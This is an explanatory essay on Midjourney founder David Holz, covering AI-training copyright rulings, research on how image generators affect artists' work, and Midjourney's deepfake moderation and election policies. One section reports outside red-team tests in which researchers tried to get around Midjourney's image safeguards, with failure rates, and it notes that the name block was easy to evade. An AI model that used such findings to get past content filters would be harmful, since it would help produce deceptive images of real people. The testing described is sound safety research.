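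The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, is the most senior court to rule on AI training so far. On 29 September 2026 it upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build an AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the summaries as copyrightable. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where Midjourney's cases are. Ross was also building a direct rival to the product it had copied from. Artists would say that Midjourney did the same to them, but Midjourney can reply that someone who wants a particular painting won't accept a new picture in its place.

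Two earlier California decisions on language models differ widely, as a law professor's July summary shows (Contreras 2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and the parties settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly. In November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams 2026) still described the law as unsettled.

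The *Kadrey* judge was particularly worried that AI could flood the market with work that competes with human authors. If courts in the Midjourney cases share that worry, whether Midjourney's training was lawful will depend partly on how image generators affect artists' incomes.

### Whether the tool costs artists work

Holz expected artists to do well. In August 2022 he told The Verge that artists using Midjourney thought it would make them much more productive and greatly improve their lives. A month later he conceded to Forbes that some companies would use AI pictures to avoid paying artists, but 80 Level quotes him predicting that those companies would "fail in the market". He thought the market would move towards "higher quality, more creativity", and that people who used AI tools to provide it would win.

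For that to happen, buyers have to notice the difference and pay for it. They probably will when they choose a film, but they may not care much about the picture above a blog post or on the cover of a cheap novel, and many illustrators rely on jobs like those. In his prediction, Holz, who sells the tools, also passes over the possibility that the people who benefit from them and the people who lose commissions will be different people.

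Some of the best early evidence comes from freelancing websites, which record every job. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analysed more than a million job posts on one such site from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared work that AI could do with work it couldn't yet do well, so that a general slump in freelancing wouldn't distort the result. In the year after Midjourney and its main rivals appeared, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, a large drop given how weak the models were. The study counted advertised jobs, so it doesn't show how much any artist earned.

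In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, such as writing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less after its release. They found similar effects on image work after image generators were released. A strong record didn't protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best were hit hardest. Holz had predicted roughly the opposite. He might fairly answer that good reviews on a freelancing site are not what he meant by "vastly more sophisticated" content, but most commercial art doesn't meet that standard either.

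*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of a large online image marketplace, gives Holz more support. After the marketplace began accepting AI-generated pictures, both the number of pictures on offer and total sales rose, so customers were evidently finding more that they wanted. But the number of artists selling pictures made without AI fell. As Holz said, the people using the tools won, though they weren't necessarily the artists who had been making a living there before.

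These results come from freelancing and stock images, mostly in the technology's early years. Salaried artists at film and game studios may have fared better or worse, and today's much stronger models could have changed the effects on all of these artists.

In May 2026, Holz said that computers will be best at repetitive work and that people might "get to only do the new exciting things", according to CEOInterviews. As the founder of Midjourney, he is an odd person to make this argument, because drawing something new is not repetitive, yet it was among the first kinds of work that generative AI learned to do.

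Dull jobs in commercial art also let beginners earn money while they learn. A senior artist may be delighted never to paint the tenth variation of a background again, but a junior artist who would have been hired to paint it loses the fee and the practice, and may never reach the exciting work.

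## Deepfakes, moderation and regulation

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording showing a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. When The Verge asked Holz in August 2022 whether Midjourney could produce realistic faces, he said he didn't think "the world needs more deepfakes, but it does need more beautiful things". At the time, he relied on a painterly default style to make fakes difficult, users' names to discourage abuse, and banned words to stop much of the rest.

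### What happened to the safeguards of 2022

Midjourney's default style gave people some protection from deepfakes by making pictures look like paintings. Midjourney would draw a celebrity's face, but Holz thought someone might need "100 hours" to find words that produced a convincing photo. A painting of Donald Trump in handcuffs can mock him, but it is unlikely to be mistaken for news. This safeguard ruled out no subject and required no judgment from moderators. However, it depended on Midjourney being bad at realistic photographs, and Holz admitted that some customers had good reasons to want them. He said the company might make a realistic version one day but "wouldn't want it to be the default". Seven months later, on 15 March 2023, Midjourney released Version 5. *What is Midjourney?* (Hetzner, 2023) described its look as photorealistic and noted that it was the default version.

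Most Midjourney pictures appeared in public Discord rooms beside the name of the user who had asked for them, which was meant to discourage misuse through embarrassment. Holz said this made people "much more regimented in how they use it". He said it didn't work on people who paid for privacy, spent a month making the most horrifying pictures they could, and then published them on Twitter for attention. A bigger weakness is that a downloaded picture no longer shows the user's name. Westemeier (2025), a student columnist who heard Holz speak at the 2025 International Science and Engineering Fair, wanted him to work on watermarking, which could let people identify a Midjourney picture wherever it ended up.

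Midjourney's public rooms made abuse easier for outsiders to find. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a group that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, searched the company's servers. It found that users had openly, and apparently without embarrassment, asked for a "paparazzi photo" of Trump's arrest and a realistic picture of Joe Biden giving Benjamin Netanyahu a million dollars.

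Midjourney's longest-lasting moderation method is a list of banned words. The software refuses any prompt that contains one, and Holz said that for realistic gore the company had "banned every word within a mile of that". A word list suits gore, which has its own vocabulary, better than deception, because a prompt for a fake photo of a president in hospital needs only his name and some ordinary words. Banning either the name or the ordinary words also blocks many harmless pictures. By March 2023, users were reporting that "Afghanistan" and "Afghan" were off-limits, according to a Washington Post article that the news site Prasashan reposted.

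Holz told the Post in September 2022 that Midjourney also had 40 human moderators in different countries, only some of them paid, and that "40 people can see a lot of what's happening".

### Trump, the Pope and the end of free trials

On 20 March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, posted pictures of police arresting Trump that he had made with Midjourney. He posted under his own name and told his followers he was making the pictures while he waited for the real arrest, but they still went viral. Higgins said Midjourney then banned him without explanation, though he told BuzzFeed he had probably been "pushing my luck". Later that week a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people.

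On 28 March Holz suspended free trials, citing "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". Headlines such as PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images go Viral* (2023) suggested a link to the fake images, but Holz told The Verge that the problem was "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images". He suspected the cause was a how-to video in China, which had coincided with a shortage of processors and was slowing the service for paying users. His explanation is believable, since every free picture costs Midjourney money. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that Holz was cracking down on deepfakes, although reporters were still linking it to deepfakes a year later.

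The day after the announcement, Holz told about 2,000 people at office hours that he was struggling with rules for depicting real people. "There's an argument to go full Disney or go full Wild West," he said, and "everything in the middle is kind of painful". In January he had told Fortune that Midjourney was "definitely more the Disney of the space". This time he placed the company in the middle and added, "I don't know how to feel about that."

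Holz's rivals had gone closer to the extremes. OpenAI blocked all pictures of politicians, while Stability AI let people download its Stable Diffusion model and use it without restriction. Both policies are easy to run because nobody has to judge whether a picture is satire or fraud, which a company in the middle has to do constantly.

### Xi Jinping and satire

The Post article also revealed that Midjourney blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, for users everywhere, while allowing Biden and Vladimir Putin. PetaPixel reported in *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) that Midjourney gave the site a portrait of Biden surrounded by Disney characters but refused the same prompt with Xi's name. The policy was already several months old; Fox News dated Holz's explanations to the summer of 2022 and reported that he had imposed the ban only after users abused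 the tool.

Holz wrote on Discord that "we just want to minimize drama". He also argued that political satire is taboo in China, so a lot of it might endanger people there or lead to them losing access to Midjourney. He thought their access did the world good, while Chinese political satire by "random people" on Midjourney added very little. He therefore called access "more important than your ability to generate satire" (quoted in Stanley-Becker and Harwell, *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*). He denied that money was the motive.

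This argument about consequences has some force if foreign jokes put Chinese users at risk. But it gives satire almost no value and leaves out Chinese people who want to criticise their government. Henry Ajder, a British AI researcher, told the Post that the ban would limit Chinese activists inside and outside the country, and called it a double standard. Holz's reasoning also has the ugly implication that the more harshly a government punishes mockery, the stronger the case for protecting its leader from it. The Post found the block easy to evade.

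### The 2024 election

By February 2024 Holz was considering similar protection for American candidates. "I make Trump pictures," he said during office hours, adding that Trump was "aesthetically really interesting", but he thought it was "probably better to just not" during the election. Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*, citing Bloomberg, reported that he was close to a 12-month ban. Boucher, a blogger who is very critical of Midjourney, quoted another remark from the Bloomberg report: "We'll probably just hammer it and not say anything."

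On 13 March, Holz told several hundred users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, reported that the Associated Press got a warning when it asked for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands at the beach, and an "abuse alert" when it tried again. Days earlier, users had been making pictures of Biden eating ice cream. Holz didn't spell out the new policy, and PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* noted that there was no official announcement.

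Holz said he didn't "really care about political speech" and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, called this "the easy way out". It was, but an 11-person company had a decent reason to take it, because banning two names requires much less judgement than deciding which Trump pictures are deceptive. The ban also blocked harmless pictures, such as those involving ice cream, along with fake arrests.

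Holz also played down what a ban could do, saying that people determined to make deepfakes would find tools that "can be fine tuned on specific people" and work better than his. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forgery, agreed that banning two politicians on one service wouldn't solve political disinformation. A ban would still have a limited benefit, because many people who would make a fake in ten seconds on a service they already pay for won't learn to fine-tune a model.

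In February 2024, Midjourney was the only maker of a leading image generator that did not join a voluntary industry pact against deceptive election deepfakes. Holz said that anyone frightened of fake images that year was "going to have a hard 2028", when every presidential candidate would have a lifelike "deepfake chatbot" with simulated talking points.

### Outside tests

The best-documented test of Midjourney's safeguards came just before the ban, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 40 prompts about the 2024 election and ran them on Midjourney and three other tools. Half the prompts were about Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half were about voting. When a plain prompt didn't work, researchers tried to get around the safeguards. They counted a run as a safety failure if it produced a picture that matched the prompt and that at least two of three assessors found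 realistic and misleading.

| Tool | Candidate prompts (20) | Voting prompts (20) | All prompts (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 0% | 55% | 28% |

Midjourney scored worse overall than DreamStudio partly because it made better pictures. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt, but obvious errors in its pictures helped its score. Midjourney also produces four pictures per prompt, and one misleading picture was enough to fail. With only 20 prompts in each half, small differences mean little. But the gap on the candidate prompts is too large for these factors to explain, since Microsoft and OpenAI had blocked all 20 and Midjourney failed on 13.

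The results also show that a ban on names could achieve little. Midjourney failed just as often on voting prompts, which produced pictures such as election workers damaging voting machines. Blocking the names Biden and Trump doesn't prevent these pictures, because they contain nobody famous.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney again after the ban. *AI election misinformation* (2024), published in June, reports that Midjourney still produced misleading pictures in half of the tests involving Biden or Trump. The testers were trying to get around the block, so these results suggest that it mostly stops people who don't try very hard. Across all six American and European politicians tested, Midjourney failed 40 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for ChatGPT. The first test had found a failure rate of 65 percent for Biden and Trump, but the announcement doesn't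 give the number of tests, so the fall to 50 percent may not mean much.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also collected 100 racist or conspiratorial pictures that Midjourney users had made, including fabricated scenes of George Floyd committing crimes. According to its report, *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images*, the company claimed at the time to have 68 moderators and guides as well as an AI moderator. The collection shows that abusive pictures got through, but not how often moderation failed, because nobody counted the pictures that the moderators had stopped.

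Later tests make the 2024 ranking look out of date. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's new image generator produced false pictures of midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026) repeated their spring tests on six image generators that month and found real safety improvements at only one company. Midjourney looked so bad in 2024 in large part because OpenAI was cautious, and that comparison may no longer hold.

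### The rules in 2026

Midjourney's current *Community Guidelines* don't prohibit pictures of real people, but users may not make any that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" someone, or offensive pictures of public figures. Users also may not make pictures for political campaigns, try to influence an election, or mislead people about where a picture came from. Read literally, the election rule bans an honest campaign poster as well as a faked picture of an arrest. The rule was already in force when the 2024 testers got their 65 percent, so Midjourney's problem then was enforcement.

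The rules most relevant to uploaded photographs concern the Editor, Midjourney's tool for altering images. Users may not use it to manipulate pictures of real people in harmful ways, and the company promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to sexualise those people. Offenders can lose their accounts without a refund. The guidelines have no separate rule for video, but they apply to "all content", including anything made in private. They don't name any politicians, so they don't show whether the temporary block on Biden and Trump has ended. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the guidelines in September 2026 and had recorded no change by 21 October.

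### How light the touch is

A light-touch approach means having few formal rules and restricting uses mainly when problems appear. Midjourney is run this way, but it has never been permissive in the way Stable Diffusion was. It bans gore, nudity and "people in showers, on toilets". It has also blocked a president's name worldwide and, according to users, the name of a country. In late 2022 Holz told the Associated Press, "we do ban people every day from the service."

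The label is a much better description of how Holz made the rules. He banned images of Xi after users abused the tool, new limits on arrest scenes seem to have followed Higgins's pictures, and the block on images of Biden and Trump came days after a damaging report. The process could be very informal. Fortune (2023) reported that when the company couldn't decide whether to allow pictures such as a woman in a bikini on a beach, it brought together a group of women, who said yes. By 2026 the written rules were no longer few, but Midjourney still reserved the right to punish people for breaking the "spirit" of the rules.

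There is a good case for letting a founder decide like this. He can block a new kind of abuse the day it appears, while a committee would take longer to agree on a definition. He can also fit the rules to the people who use the service, and those who dislike the results can cancel. *Lessons from David Holz* quotes him telling The Register in 2022 that he wanted "one beautiful social space" where people could make things together "and not be offended". A rule written for the whole internet wouldn't produce that. He blocked words in response to complaints from users in the countries concerned, and asking a group of women about bikinis was probably better than letting a mostly male industry guess.

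To minimise "drama", Holz refused to publish the banned words, so users could not see all the rules they were expected to follow. In February 2024 Bloomberg found that a newer version of Midjourney blocked altered pictures of Trump, while an older one would still show him covered in spaghetti. The guidelines warn that a prompt may break the rules even if the software accepts it, and they list warnings, time-outs and bans but no way to appeal. The 2023 version said, "We are not a democracy." The current version adds that the company takes feedback "very seriously", but it gives banned users no new rights. Holz also has no investor who might overrule him. In early 2023 Midjourney's lawyers told a court that he was the only person with a financial interest in the company.

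The strongest objection is that deepfakes can harm people who never joined Midjourney. Someone whose face appears in a humiliating fake, or a voter who believes one, can't pressure the company by cancelling a subscription. Holz can know his community extremely well and still give these people too little weight, because they don't attend his office hours. Protecting outsiders is the usual reason for having laws as well as company rules.

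### What he has said about regulation

Holz's remarks on regulation are few and general. In August 2022 he compared AI to water to argue that danger doesn't justify a ban. That September he told Forbes that "the technology itself isn't the problem" and that one has to balance "the freedom to do something with the freedom to be protected", according to *Lessons from David Holz*.

People can oppose banning AI and still support regulating it. Governments regulate water heavily, limiting what people may put in it and inspecting dams, and few people see this as opposition to water. So the metaphor supports regulation at least as well as it supports leaving companies alone. The remark about two freedoms is sensible, but almost everyone in the debate could agree with it because it leaves open how much protection people need and who should decide. Holz balanced the two himself in the case of Xi,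 putting Chinese users' access ahead of everyone else's satire.

Holz doesn't appear to have taken a public position on any particular AI law or on the calls in 2026 to slow AI development. His general remarks are consistent with either supporting or opposing a law requiring watermarks, or a pause.
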